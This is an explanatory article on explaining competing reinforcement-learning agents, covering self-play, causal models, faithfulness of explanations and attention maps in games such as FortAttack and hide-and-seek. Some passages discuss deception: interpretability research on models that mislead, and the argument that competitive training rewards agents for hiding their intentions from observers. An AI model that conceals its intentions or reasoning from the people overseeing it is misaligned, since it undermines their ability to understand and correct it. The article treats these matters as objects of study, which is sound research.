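# Explaining the decisions of competing reinforcement-learning agents with attention maps and causal analysis

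## Agents, opponents and what counts as an explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Such agents have outplayed human experts at Go, chess and poker. In these games the environment includes an opponent, which is often learning too.

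Training against a learning opponent can produce tactics that no programmer wrote, such as feints, blocks and ambushes. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain what trained agents do. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and found no agreed way to classify the methods. The survey sorts them by whether they try to explain the agent's whole behaviour, one stretch of play or a single action. Little of this work deals with several agents at once, and Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call interpretability in that setting "anecdotal".

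### Policies, rewards and games

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to the probabilities of its actions. Today it is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that training changes. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained policies of this kind to race small quadcopters through gates. Each policy takes in 42 numbers: the drone's own velocity and orientation, the corners of the next two gates, and the position and velocity of the rival drone. It outputs a thrust and three rates of rotation. The network has four hidden layers with 1,408 artificial neurons, none of which has a human-readable label.

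A partially observable Markov game is the usual formal description of an environment that several agents share. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one round as follows.

1. The environment is in some state *s*.
2. Each agent *i* receives an observation *oᵢ*, which may show only part of the state. A Go player sees the whole board, while a poker player cannot see the other hands.
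3. Each agent draws an action *aᵢ* from its policy *πᵢ*(*aᵢ* | *oᵢ*). Together the actions make up the joint action (*a₁*, …, *aₙ*).
4. The environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the joint action, and sends each agent a reward *rᵢ* of its own.

Agent *i* learns to maximise the expected value of Σ *γᵗ rᵢ,ₜ*, the sum of its rewards over time, where the discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as a function of the state and the agent's own action. This is too narrow for a contest, where the reward also depends on what the opponent does at the same moment. The general form is *rᵢ*(*s*, *a₁*, …, *aₙ*).

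A game is zero-sum when the players' payoffs always add up to zero. With two players, one side's gain is the other side's loss, as in chess or Go. Many contests between two sides are not zero-sum. In the drone race, a policy earns 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. It also receives a small penalty for violent rotation and a penalty for crashing, so if two drones collide, both lose points. Pasumarti and colleagues therefore describe the race as general-sum, the term for every game that is not zero-sum.

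### Self-play and emergent behaviour

Self-play is training in which an agent's opponents are current or past copies of itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a general scheme in which the trainer keeps a population of policies. Each new policy trains against opponents from that population and then joins it. The trainer then measures how the members perform against one another and updates the probability of choosing each as an opponent. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common practical version, in which one side stays frozen while the other adapts to it, and then the roles swap. A known risk is that a policy fits itself to a single opponent and loses its ability to beat earlier ones. Sampling from a pool of past opponents, with more weight on the difficult ones, reduces that risk. The racing drones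 were trained in a similar way, except that two networks with separate parameters trained at the same time, and the researchers kept the one that had collected more reward.

Emergent behaviour is a tactic that arises from training and interaction and that nobody programmed or directly rewarded. Every tactic that survives training helps to earn reward somehow, so a tactic counts as directly rewarded only if the reward includes a term specifically for it. Earlier racing systems gave points for overtaking, so overtaking was not emergent in those systems. Pasumarti and colleagues left out that term and the usual points for progress towards the next gate, and their drones still overtook and blocked. In one real-world race, the leading drone swung wide as it entered a gate and forced its pursuer into the frame.

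The same researchers compared their agent's flight against a live rival with its flight against a crashed one. Its top speed was 9.9 metres per second against the live rival and 8.7 against the crashed one, and its speed at the final gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4. They call the slower flight risk-averse because the bonuses for being first are safe once the rival is out, so the agent has no reason to hurry. This explanation is an interpretation of the measured speeds, although a sensible one given the reward.

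Self-play can produce both clever tactics and mistakes that nobody programmed. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent for Generals.io, a strategy game on a grid in which each player hunts for the other's base. The agent learned to set up "islands" of its own cells inside enemy territory and launch surprise attacks from them. In a few games it also got stuck in dead ends between mountains, or kept capturing castles while the enemy was attacking it.

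### Four meanings of "why did it do that?"

Someone who asks why the leading drone swung wide may be asking any of four questions, and a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

The wide line may depend on the six numbers that give the rival's position and velocity, or only on the corners of the gate. The flights against a crashed drone suggest that the rival's numbers matter, but they don't show which ones, because a crash changes position and velocity together.

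**What was the action for?** Here the obvious answer is "to keep the lead". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of what the field can learn from philosophy and psychology, uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". Physics explains how planets came to be round, but their roundness has no purpose, whereas people make ball bearings round so that they roll. A trained policy doesn't fit neatly into either category. Training kept the wide line because it scored, but no engineer asked for it, and the network need not contain anything that represents a goal. It is safer to treat the question as being about what the action achieves in the game. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) treats "why" similarly, as a question about how well a system's behaviour fits its environment.

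**What in training produced the habit?** An answer would mention the 10 points for leading, compared with 5 for following, and the rivals the policy met during training. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) places such factors in the "causal history of reasons", a category from the psychology of action that covers whatever gives rise to the reasons an agent acts on. For reinforcement learning, the paper includes the reward function and emergent behaviour in this category.

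**What computation in the network chose it?** This question about mechanism can be answered at more than one level. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A cash register, for example, computes sums. Its procedure may be to add decimal digits from the right and carry, and its parts may be cogs or silicon. One of the paper's test cases is deception, which is close to a feint in a game. At the level of procedure, the question is how a model represents the true state of affairs alongside the intention to mislead. At the level of parts, it is which layers or units carry this out. According to the paper, most existing research has studied the parts, with much less attention to what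 function the behaviour serves.

Biologists have distinguished between similar questions for decades. Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about the function, mechanism, development and evolution of any animal behaviour. He and colleagues recommend Tinbergen's scheme to AI researchers. His questions match the four here only loosely, because he would count the influence of inputs as part of the mechanism.

All four questions usually imply a comparison. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* stresses that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative. "Why did it swing wide instead of flying straight?" and "Why did it swing wide instead of slowing down?" are about the same manoeuvre but can have different answers.

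### Association, intervention and counterfactual

When a driver brakes hard and does not crash, we can ask whether the braking prevented the crash. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses braking to separate three kinds of statement, each of which needs stronger knowledge than the last. Some invented figures show how much they can differ. Suppose that something runs into the road on one drive in ten. Nine drivers in ten are attentive and brake hard when that happens, and nobody brakes hard otherwise. Hard braking stops the car in time unless the road is wet, which it is on one drive in five. These chances are independent.

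An association is a pattern in observed data. In the driving records, 20 per cent of drives with hard braking end in a crash, compared with about 1 per cent of all other drives. A naive reader would conclude that braking is dangerous.

Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. If a device made every car brake hard at the critical moment, 2 per cent of all drives would end in a crash, those with both an obstacle and a wet road. If a device prevented hard braking, 10 per cent would. Hard braking therefore reduces crashes, the opposite of what the records suggested. The records were misleading because the obstacle is a confounder, a variable that affects both the supposed cause (braking) and its effect (the crash).

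A counterfactual states what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. Suppose a car stops for an obstacle only if the driver brakes and the road is dry. On one drive, the driver brakes for an obstacle and the car stops, so the road must have been dry. If the driver had not braked, the car would have crashed, which means braking prevented the crash. On another drive, with an obstacle and a wet road, the car would have crashed either way. The average effect of braking is the same for both drives, so it doesn't show what braking did on either one.

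A structural causal model puts this reasoning into a form that a computer can use. It is a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value from its direct causes and outside influences. In the standard definition, which Bareinboim and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it has four parts: the variables *V* that the model explains, the outside influences *U* that it leaves unexplained, one function *fᵢ* for each variable in *V*, and a probability distribution over *U*. Each equation has the form *vᵢ* ← *fᵢ*(*paᵢ*, *uᵢ*), where *paᵢ* stands for the direct causes ("parents") of *vᵢ* inside the model. For the driver, the outside influences are chance, attention and the weather, and the equations are:

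- obstacle ← chance
- braking ← obstacle and attentive driver
- crash ← obstacle and (no braking or wet road)

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, explain how the model handles the two harder kinds of question, interventions and counterfactuals. To intervene, one replaces the variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. The notation *P*(crash | do(braking)) distinguishes the result from the observed *P*(crash | braking). For a counterfactual, one first infers the outside influences from what actually happened, then changes the equation and reruns the model with those same influences. Deng and colleagues note that one generally cannot collect counterfactual data, because the same event does not happen twice. A computer game is a partial exception, since a researcher can restore a saved position and the same random numbers.

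Recorded decisions can mislead even when there are many of them. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinic in which physicians give the better of two drugs only to the oldest fifth of patients, none of whom would recover on either drug. In the records, the better drug therefore has a recovery rate of zero, while the worse drug has a higher one. Recordings of games have the same weakness. For example, two players may move together because one reacts to the other or because both react to the ball.

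An explanation needs a different one of the three kinds of statement depending on the question it answers. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* matches "what happened?" to association, "how did it happen?" to intervention and "why did it happen?" to counterfactuals. It ranks the why-question as the hardest because answering it requires counterfactuals.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of a decision can convince everybody and still be wrong about what produced it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what produced the decision. They wrote about software that processes language, but the distinction applies to any trained network.

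Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an imaginary system that highlights the words on which a model supposedly relied. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and they do better at their task, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether. Anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

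Descriptions of play contain many plausible explanations that nobody has tested. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* describes its agent as capturing castles "without realizing that it is being attacked". That may be true, but the network may instead have registered the attack and still ranked the castles higher. The replay looks the same in both cases, but a developer would have to fix a different problem in each.

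*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they measure faithfulness with proxies, each of which rests on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in the literature. The first is that two models make the same decisions only if they reason in the same way, so a method is suspect if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. The second is that similar decisions on similar inputs should get similar explanations. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and each contributes independently. If so, erasing the parts that an explanation ranks highest should change the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the third assumption, and it looks doubtful for games, where the position of one piece often matters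 only because of the position of another.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that the test must be able to refute the explanation. One way to meet it is to use the explanation to predict what the model would do under changed conditions, then make the change and check the prediction. No explanation will pass every such test. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simpler than the network loses information, so it will disagree with the network on some inputs. They conclude that faithfulness comes in degrees, and that a method may be faithful enough for some tasks or some regions of the input but not for others.

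### The two-gate game

A small game can show many of the difficulties that competition adds. An attacker and a guard each pick the left or right gate at the same time. If they pick the same gate, the attacker scores 0. Otherwise, the attacker scores 2 points for the left gate or 1 for the right. The guard loses whatever the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum. The table shows the attacker's score.

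| | Guard picks left | Guard picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker picks left** | 0 | 2 |
| **Attacker picks right** | 1 | 0 |

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can gather evidence about an agent's decisions by observing it or by intervening. They can observe it by reading numbers off the network while it plays, such as attention weights, which set how much of one input element the network passes on to its next step. Recorded games are also observational evidence, and a causal model fitted to them supports conclusions about interventions only as far as its assumptions hold. Researchers can intervene by altering the input and checking whether the decision changes, or go further by replaying a game with one action changed or overwriting part of the network's internal activity. Poupart and colleagues would like to see overwriting techniques used far more on agents that learn together. Researchers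 can also leave the agent alone and replace its opponent with one trained to defeat it, which exposes weaknesses that ordinary play may never reveal. Experiments with human participants are a separate kind of test, measuring whether people predict or use the agent better when given an explanation. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, a good result in such an experiment is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

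## Why a learning opponent makes behaviour harder to explain

When an agent trains alone, a researcher can usually look up the rules of its environment. An opponent that also learns is a second network, as hard to interpret as the first, and its behaviour changes during training. Five separate arguments support the claim that this makes an agent's decisions harder to explain. They rest on different premises, so some may apply to a given game when others do not.

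### An action is good only against some opponents

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent strategy. In the two-gate game, suppose the guard picks the left gate with probability *q*. The attacker then scores 2(1 − *q*) on average by going left and *q* by going right, so left is the best response when *q* is below 2/3 and right when it is above. Even with the whole score table, someone who sees the attacker go left can't tell whether that was a good choice without knowing *q*.

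The effect of an agent's action depends on what its opponent does, and the opponent follows a policy that is not part of the agent. An explanation of what the action was for therefore has to mention the opponent.

In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz trained three pursuer drones to catch a fourth drone, the evader. In one capture, the pursuers split up and pushed the evader towards the edge of a zone in the middle of the arena. The edge exists only as a penalty in the evader's reward, and the pursuers can cross it freely. The manoeuvre makes sense only because the evader has learned to stay inside the zone. Gavin and Bronz had introduced the penalty because the evader had previously flown close to the outer walls, exploiting the pursuers' learned tendency to keep away from them.

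In their test flights, the pursuers' success depended heavily on the opponent. One team trained only against an evader that followed fixed rules, and caught it in 65.2 per cent of flights. Against the strongest learned evader, the same team with the same network succeeded in 3.5 per cent of flights, and a pursuer crashed in 84.3 per cent. In recorded games, the opponent's style can also be a confounder, because it influences both what the agent does and who wins.

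Broad training can weaken this dependence on the opponent. Pursuers trained against a pool of past opponents caught all five kinds of evader in the tests between 77 and 93 per cent of the time, so an explanation of their flying can refer less to any particular rival. It can't leave rivals out entirely, because those five evaders are a small sample of the possible ones. Explaining the purpose of a decision still requires considering the opponent, but the mechanism can be explained entirely from within the agent, because the opponent can affect a decision only through what the agent observes and what training has left in its network.

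### Good play can be random

A player with a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. The two-gate game requires one, because a guard can block any predictable attacker.

Suppose the attacker goes left with probability *p*. If the guard picks left, the attacker scores 1 − *p* on average. If the guard picks right, the attacker scores 2*p*. A guard that knows *p* will pick whichever gate gives the attacker less, so the attacker does best when the two are equal:

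1 − *p* = 2*p*, which gives *p* = 1/3 and an expected score of 2/3.

The guard can reason in the same way. It wants the attacker to gain equally little from either gate:

2(1 − *q*) = *q*, which gives *q* = 2/3 and again an expected score of 2/3.

Neither side can now do better by changing its strategy alone. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium.

The attacker goes to the left gate, the more valuable one, only one time in three, because the guard is usually there. If the left gate were worth 3 points instead of 2, the attacker would go left even less often, one time in four. The explanation "It went left because left is worth more" is therefore plausible but reverses the effect of the gate's value.

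At the equilibrium, both gates give the attacker 2/3 of a point on average, so nothing in the state favours either one in a particular round. The network outputs the probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and a random number then determines the choice, so there is no further reason why the attacker went left instead of right. The score table does explain the probabilities. A researcher who alters an input to test an explanation should therefore compare the probabilities before and after, since a single choice can change by chance.

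Removing the randomness doesn't solve the problem. If the attacker always took its most probable action, it would go right every time. A guard that noticed would go right too, and the attacker would score nothing.

Some games require far more randomness than this. In Blotto, each player secretly divides an army among several battlefields and wins those where it has the larger force. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) points out that a player must choose with equal probability among all ways of assigning the same divisions to the battlefields, because an opponent could exploit any preference. There is then no reason why the largest division went to one battlefield rather than another.

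The argument doesn't apply to every contest. In chess and Go, players take turns and see the whole board, so there is always an optimal strategy that involves no randomness. Even in a game that requires randomness, a trained agent may not be playing at the equilibrium. If the guard picks left nine times out of ten, the attacker should go right every time, and the guard's preference for left explains why. Agents may also act randomly because their trainers made them try new actions, rather than to be unpredictable. To tell these cases apart, a researcher can remove the randomness and check whether a new opponent learns to exploit the agent.

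### A habit may answer a rival that no longer exists

From one agent's point of view, the opponent is part of the environment. If we assume for simplicity that the opponent sees the whole state, the probability that agent *i*'s action *aᵢ* leads from state *s* to state *s′* is

*P*(*s′* | *s*, *aᵢ*) = Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*) *π₋ᵢ*(*a₋ᵢ* | *s*),

where *a₋ᵢ* is the opponent's action, *π₋ᵢ* is its policy, and the sum runs over all its possible actions. Training changes *π₋ᵢ*, so the left-hand side changes too, although the rules of the game have stayed the same. This is non-stationarity. An action that worked well last week may do nothing today, and the network may still have the habit.

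A well-known example is the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019). A team of hiders tries to stay out of the seekers' sight in a simulated space with boxes and ramps that agents can move or lock in place. The reward depends on whether the seekers can see the hiders, and agents get nothing extra for using the objects. Training went through six phases.

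| Episodes of training | Side that changed | New tactic | What it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away | – |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a fort out of boxes | Chasing |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Climb over the walls on a ramp | Forts |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps before the seekers can use them | Climbing |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" on it to the fort | Locked ramps |
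| Later | Hiders | Lock the boxes as well | Surfing |

Surfing works because the simulation lets an agent move a box while standing on it. OpenAI's post about the experiment, *emergent tool use*, reports that the researchers hadn't known the environment supported some of these strategies.

In the last phase, the hiders still lock the ramps, although no seeker is using them to climb over a wall. They developed this habit about 270 million episodes before surfing appeared, in response to seekers that behaved differently. Someone who saw only the final games would need the training history to learn why the habit began.

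However, an old habit can still be useful. Perhaps the final seekers don't use ramps against the fort because the hiders lock them. Recordings of the final agents can't show whether the locking is a useful precaution or a leftover habit, because the ramps are locked in both cases. A direct test would be to leave a ramp unlocked and let the final seekers play.

Some training methods also reuse earlier opponents. Gavin and Bronz trained their drones against a pool of earlier opponents in half of all episodes, so that the drones would not forget how to beat them. A habit that works against an opponent in such a pool still earns reward, so an explanation of an agent's behaviour has to include the pool and not just the most recent opponent.

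### Strategies can beat each other in cycles

Strength in a competitive game is not always transitive. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper. The common explanation that an agent's behaviour changed because the agent became stronger assumes transitivity, so it can fail in such games.

The two-gate game also has a cycle. Suppose the attacker always goes left and the guard learns to pick left. The attacker then does best by switching to right, and the guard does best by following. Next, the attacker switches back to left, the guard follows again, and both are back where they started, even though each change improved the score of the side that made it. Saying that the attacker changed because its new strategy was better is true at each step, but it doesn't explain why the attacker now goes left.

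Czarnecki and colleagues proved that many ordinary games contain extremely long cycles of strategies. In their construction, each strategy has a number, which a player using it encodes in the early moves. The player reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves, looks up the pair in a table, and wins or loses on purpose, as the table prescribes. The table can contain any pattern of results, including one very long cycle. The length of the cycle depends on how much information the players can exchange before the result is settled. In Go, each player can encode about 1,000 bits in the order in which it places stones on 180 points of its own half of the board, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. For noughts and crosses, the same method guarantees that any pattern of results is possible among 47 strategies.

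Nobody would seriously play such strategies, and Czarnecki and colleagues say they are weak. They suggest that most games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top. Its height represents the strength of strategies, and its width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat each other in cycles. The shape is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, so the best players differ mostly in skill, while average players often win or lose because of how their styles match up.

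To check this, they took nine two-player games and collected about 1,000 agents for each. Most of the agents were search programs with different search depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. For each game, they computed the equilibrium mixture of all the agents, removed the agents that appeared in it, and repeated this with the rest. This sorted the agents into layers, and the largest layers were at middling strength. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 recorded games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), where cycles were strongest among players with middling ratings.

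Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated training on these agents. They started with a small population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in every game. Above a certain size, which varied by game, almost all runs ended with the strongest agents. A small training pool can therefore appear to improve while only going in circles, and a larger pool usually prevents this.

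The spinning top is also the best reply to the argument. If cycles shrink near the top, "it became stronger" is more informative about an expert agent than about a mediocre one. This reply has limits, because noughts and crosses alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies, so 1,000 agents are a tiny sample, and search programs may not resemble trained networks. Even among the strongest agents for Go on a 3 × 3 board, some variety of style remained necessary. A strong agent can also lose to an adversarial policy, which is trained specifically to defeat it. Anyone who claims that an agent became stronger should therefore specify against which opponents, including its own earlier rivals.

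### Hidden information makes legible behaviour costly

Many contests reward players for hiding information, such as their cards in poker or their choice of gate in the two-gate game. An opponent that can predict an agent's actions from its visible behaviour can take points from that agent. Training therefore tends to remove visible signs of what the agent is about to do, which human observers would also have used to understand it.

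The two-gate game shows how much an attacker can lose by revealing its choice. Suppose the attacker leans towards one gate before moving, and the guard can see the lean. If the lean always matches the attacker's choice, the guard blocks it every time and the attacker's average score falls from 2/3 to 0. If the lean matches with probability *r*, where *r* is at least 1/2, the attacker can average at most 2(1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*), even after adjusting how often it chooses each gate. When the lean matches three times in four, that maximum is 0.4. Training that maximises the score would remove the lean or make it misleading.

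Training runs offer some support for the idea that competition can reward agents for hiding their intentions. In hide-and-seek, hiders earn reward by concealing their position rather than their intention. The team game FortAttack is a closer example, because attackers learned to deceive a guard.

A researcher can see much more than an opponent can, including the attacker's probabilities before it moves, every hidden card and every random number. Gavin and Bronz already use this advantage in training. A separate value network, which estimates future reward and plays no part in flying the drones, receives every drone's exact position and velocity and the opposing side's actions, while the policies that fly the drones receive only local observations. An agent may be rewarded for concealing behaviour that an opponent can observe, but its network gets no reward for having activations that are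 hard to read. Concealment is therefore a problem mainly for people who try to explain an agent by watching it play. It is also a reason not to publish explanations during a match, since the opponent could use them.

### What training records can explain

The final agent is hard to understand in isolation because its opponent was learning too. However, researchers can save copies of both agents and record measurements throughout training, then use these records to find out where a habit came from.

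*Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers that learn to break into simulated computer networks. The networks had 12 to 500 machines and ran in CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator in which the attacker starts with one machine, sees little of the network, and earns more reward for taking over more important machines. Most of the attackers learned by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*.

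Goel and colleagues recorded these estimates during training and averaged them over the states that the attacker had visited. At first the averages were low and similar for all actions, but later one action had a clearly higher average. In the 12-machine network, this action was a probe that checks whether a machine runs Linux, and it stood out by episode 25. In chain-shaped networks of 22 and 100 machines, the action was cracking a password store on Windows, and it stood out by episode 35. The averages can be used to date a preference to within a few episodes, but they don't explain a particular move, because the action with the highest average can still be a poor choice in many states.

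They also recorded the temporal-difference error, which measures how far an estimate was from what happened next:

*δ* = *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available there. A large error means that the outcome surprised the network, in the sense that its estimate was wrong.

In one experiment, a scripted defender disabled the attacker's favourite action twice during training. It first blocked the Linux probe, and the average error rose about sevenfold while the reward hardly dipped. It later blocked connections to a Git server, a store for program code, which had become the attacker's favourite action. The error rose again, but by less. Somebody looking only at the reward would have missed most of this reorganisation. Goel and colleagues think the second disturbance was smaller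 because the attacker had diversified after the first. The second action may also have mattered less, and both explanations fit the measurements.

Another scripted defender restored each captured machine with a probability of 30 per cent. Under this constant disruption, the error stayed high throughout training instead of peaking sharply, as it did when the defence changed suddenly. The attacker's reward settled at about 60 to 70 per cent of its level without a defender.

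Records can also reveal a training failure before the results do. In the 500-machine network, Goel and colleagues trained an attacker with a different method, proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the action probabilities directly in small steps. Between episodes 19 and 25, the policy went from spreading its probability over many actions to putting nearly all of it on one. The reward fell only afterwards. From episode 28 to the final episode, 50, the attacker's preferred action was always to connect to a Git server. Goel and colleagues call the sequence a causal ordering, but the order of events in one run doesn't prove that the loss of variety caused the failure. To test that, they would have to prevent the loss and check whether the reward still fell.

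They did make such a comparison for prioritised replay, a technique that trains the network more often on experiences with a large error. They trained attackers with and without it, and in the two largest networks the attackers trained with it did worse. Because this is an intervention, it is good evidence that the technique harmed performance in those networks. Their explanation, that it repeated surprising experiences that no longer mattered, relies on the recorded errors and is less certain.

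Two sides that learn together are harder to explain than this. Goel and colleagues scheduled each patch, so they knew exactly when it occurred. They leave attackers and defenders that adapt to each other for future work. If both sides change a little at every step, a peak in the error doesn't point to a single cause. The reward is even less informative, because it can stay level whether neither side is learning or both are improving at the same rate.

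Baker and colleagues dealt with this by tracking behaviour directly, using statistics such as how much the agents moved boxes and ramps. The order in which these statistics changed is evidence that ramp-locking developed in response to climbing. This evidence is fairly convincing because ramp-locking appeared about 10 million episodes after climbing and physically prevents it. Rerunning the training with seekers that never learn to climb would be a stronger test. The method also requires someone to choose the right statistics, which is difficult for an unexpected tactic like surfing.

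### Cooperative and single-agent settings

Some of these difficulties also arise between teammates. A pass in football is good only if a teammate runs to meet it, so the reason for the pass lies partly outside the agent that makes it. The quality of a lone agent's actions also depends on its environment, but its designers can usually write that environment down, whereas a teammate's policy is another network.

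Non-stationarity also affects teammates that learn at the same time, since each has to adapt to the others' changing behaviour. It can even affect an agent that is the only learner. In the experiment with patches, only the attacker was learning, but its favourite action lost its value because somebody had changed the network it was attacking.

Agents mostly don't need randomness when there is no conflict of interest. A lone agent, or a team that shares one score, always has an optimal policy with no randomness if it sees the whole state. Randomness can still help an agent without memory that can't tell two situations apart. For example, a robot that sees the same blank wall on both sides of a corridor may get stuck if it always turns the same way.

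When there is only one score to improve, strategies can't form a cycle in which each beats the last. Every real improvement raises that score, so a series of improvements can never return to where it started.

Within a team, being easy to predict helps the other agents coordinate. Many contests therefore give agents reasons both to be predictable and to conceal what they will do. The three pursuer drones all earn the reward for a catch, so each benefits if the other two can predict it but is at a disadvantage if the evader can.

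## Reading attention weights in agents that compete

An agent that faces several other players has to combine what it observes about all of them before it acts. Many networks do this with attention, a computation that gives each of the other players a weight and passes on more information about those with larger weights. These weights are convenient for explaining decisions because the network already computes them and a researcher can draw them on a picture of the game. If a guard gives one attacker a weight of 0.9, this suggests that the guard is watching that attacker, but how far this reading is justified depends on what the network does with the weights.

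### From scores to weights

Suppose a guard faces several attackers. The network represents the guard and each attacker as a vector, a list of numbers. It then computes attention in four steps.

1. The network computes a query *q* from the guard's vector, and a key *kⱼ* and a value *vⱼ* from the vector of each attacker *j*.
2. It gives each attacker a score, *sⱼ* = *q* · *kⱼ* / *c*. The dot means that it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The constant *c* keeps the scores from growing too large.
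3. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, *αⱼ* = exp(*sⱼ*) / Σ exp(*sₘ*), where the sum runs over all the attackers. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
4. The network multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. This sum, Σ *αⱼ vⱼ*, is all that the attention step passes on about the attackers.

If a charging attacker scores 2 and a quiet one scores 0, their weights are exp(2)/(exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and 1/8.39 = 0.12. If their values are the single numbers 0.1 and 3, the charging attacker contributes 0.88 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the sum, and the quiet one contributes 0.12 × 3 = 0.36. A map of the weights would show a guard attending almost entirely to the charging attacker, yet four-fifths of the sum comes from the quiet one.

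A large weight therefore does not always mean a large influence, and influence can be measured in more than one way. One way is to remove an attacker and see how much the sum changes. Removing the charging attacker would give the quiet one the full weight of 1 and raise the sum from 0.45 to 3, while removing the quiet attacker would only lower the sum to 0.1. By this measure the charging attacker matters more, because its large weight was reducing the quiet attacker's contribution. The weights also do not show how strongly the later layers react to a change in the sum.

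Attention weights are also relative, so adding 100 to both attackers' scores leaves the weights unchanged. When only one attacker is left, its weight is 1 even if it poses no threat.

### The decoy in FortAttack

*Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams* (Deka and Sycara, 2020) uses attention of this kind in FortAttack, a game in which five guards defend a fort against five attackers. Every agent observes the position, orientation and velocity of all the others, and can move, turn and shoot a laser. The attackers win if one of them reaches the fort, and the guards win if they kill all the attackers or hold them off until time runs out. All members of a team use the same network, so nobody assigns roles in advance.

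During training, one team's rewards rose as the other's fell, and Deka and Sycara examined the play at the peaks and troughs. After a period of random movement, the guards learned to flash their lasers continuously in front of the fort. The attackers responded by approaching from all directions so that one could slip in from the side, and the guards responded by spreading out. Most of the attackers then advanced on the right while one waited on the left and went in once the guards were busy. Finally, the guards spread out more widely and shot the attackers before any could get through.

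Deka and Sycara showed how the decoy worked by drawing rings around the agents in one episode, each sized in proportion to the attention weight guard 1 gave that agent. At first the rings around the distant attackers were small and roughly equal. Attacker 8's ring grew as the attacker charged from the right. Attacker 9 approached quietly, and its ring grew only when it had nearly reached the fort, too late to stop it. Deka and Sycara describe this as the attackers deceiving the guard.

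The map supports only part of this account. It shows that one guard's weights followed the charging attacker first and the quiet one later, but not that this is why the guard failed to shoot attacker 9. Agents in FortAttack turn by a fixed angle at each step, so a guard that had turned right to shoot attacker 8 may have had no time to turn back, whatever its weights were. The late growth of the ring around attacker 9 may also be partly arithmetic, because each death raises the survivors' weights if dead attackers drop out of the sum.

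A small weight also does not mean that attacker 9 had little effect on guard 1. FortAttack uses one vector for each attacker as both its key and its value, which ties the weight to the contribution only partly. Suppose that the guard's query is (2, 0), the charging attacker's vector is (2, 0), the quiet attacker's is (0, 3), and the constant *c* is 2. The scores are again 2 and 0, with weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the sum is (1.76, 0.36). The second number comes entirely from the quiet attacker. If the later layers use that number to decide whether to turn left, the quiet attacker determines the decision despite its small weight.

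The word "deceived" implies that the charge on the right succeeds because it draws the guards away from the left. This is plausible because, during training, the tactic appeared after the guards had learned to spread out and stopped winning once the guards covered more ground. A researcher could test this explanation by restoring the same position without the charge and letting attacker 9 run for the fort alone. If the guards then shot it every time, the charge had let it through. Deka and Sycara illustrate the episode but don't report such an experiment.

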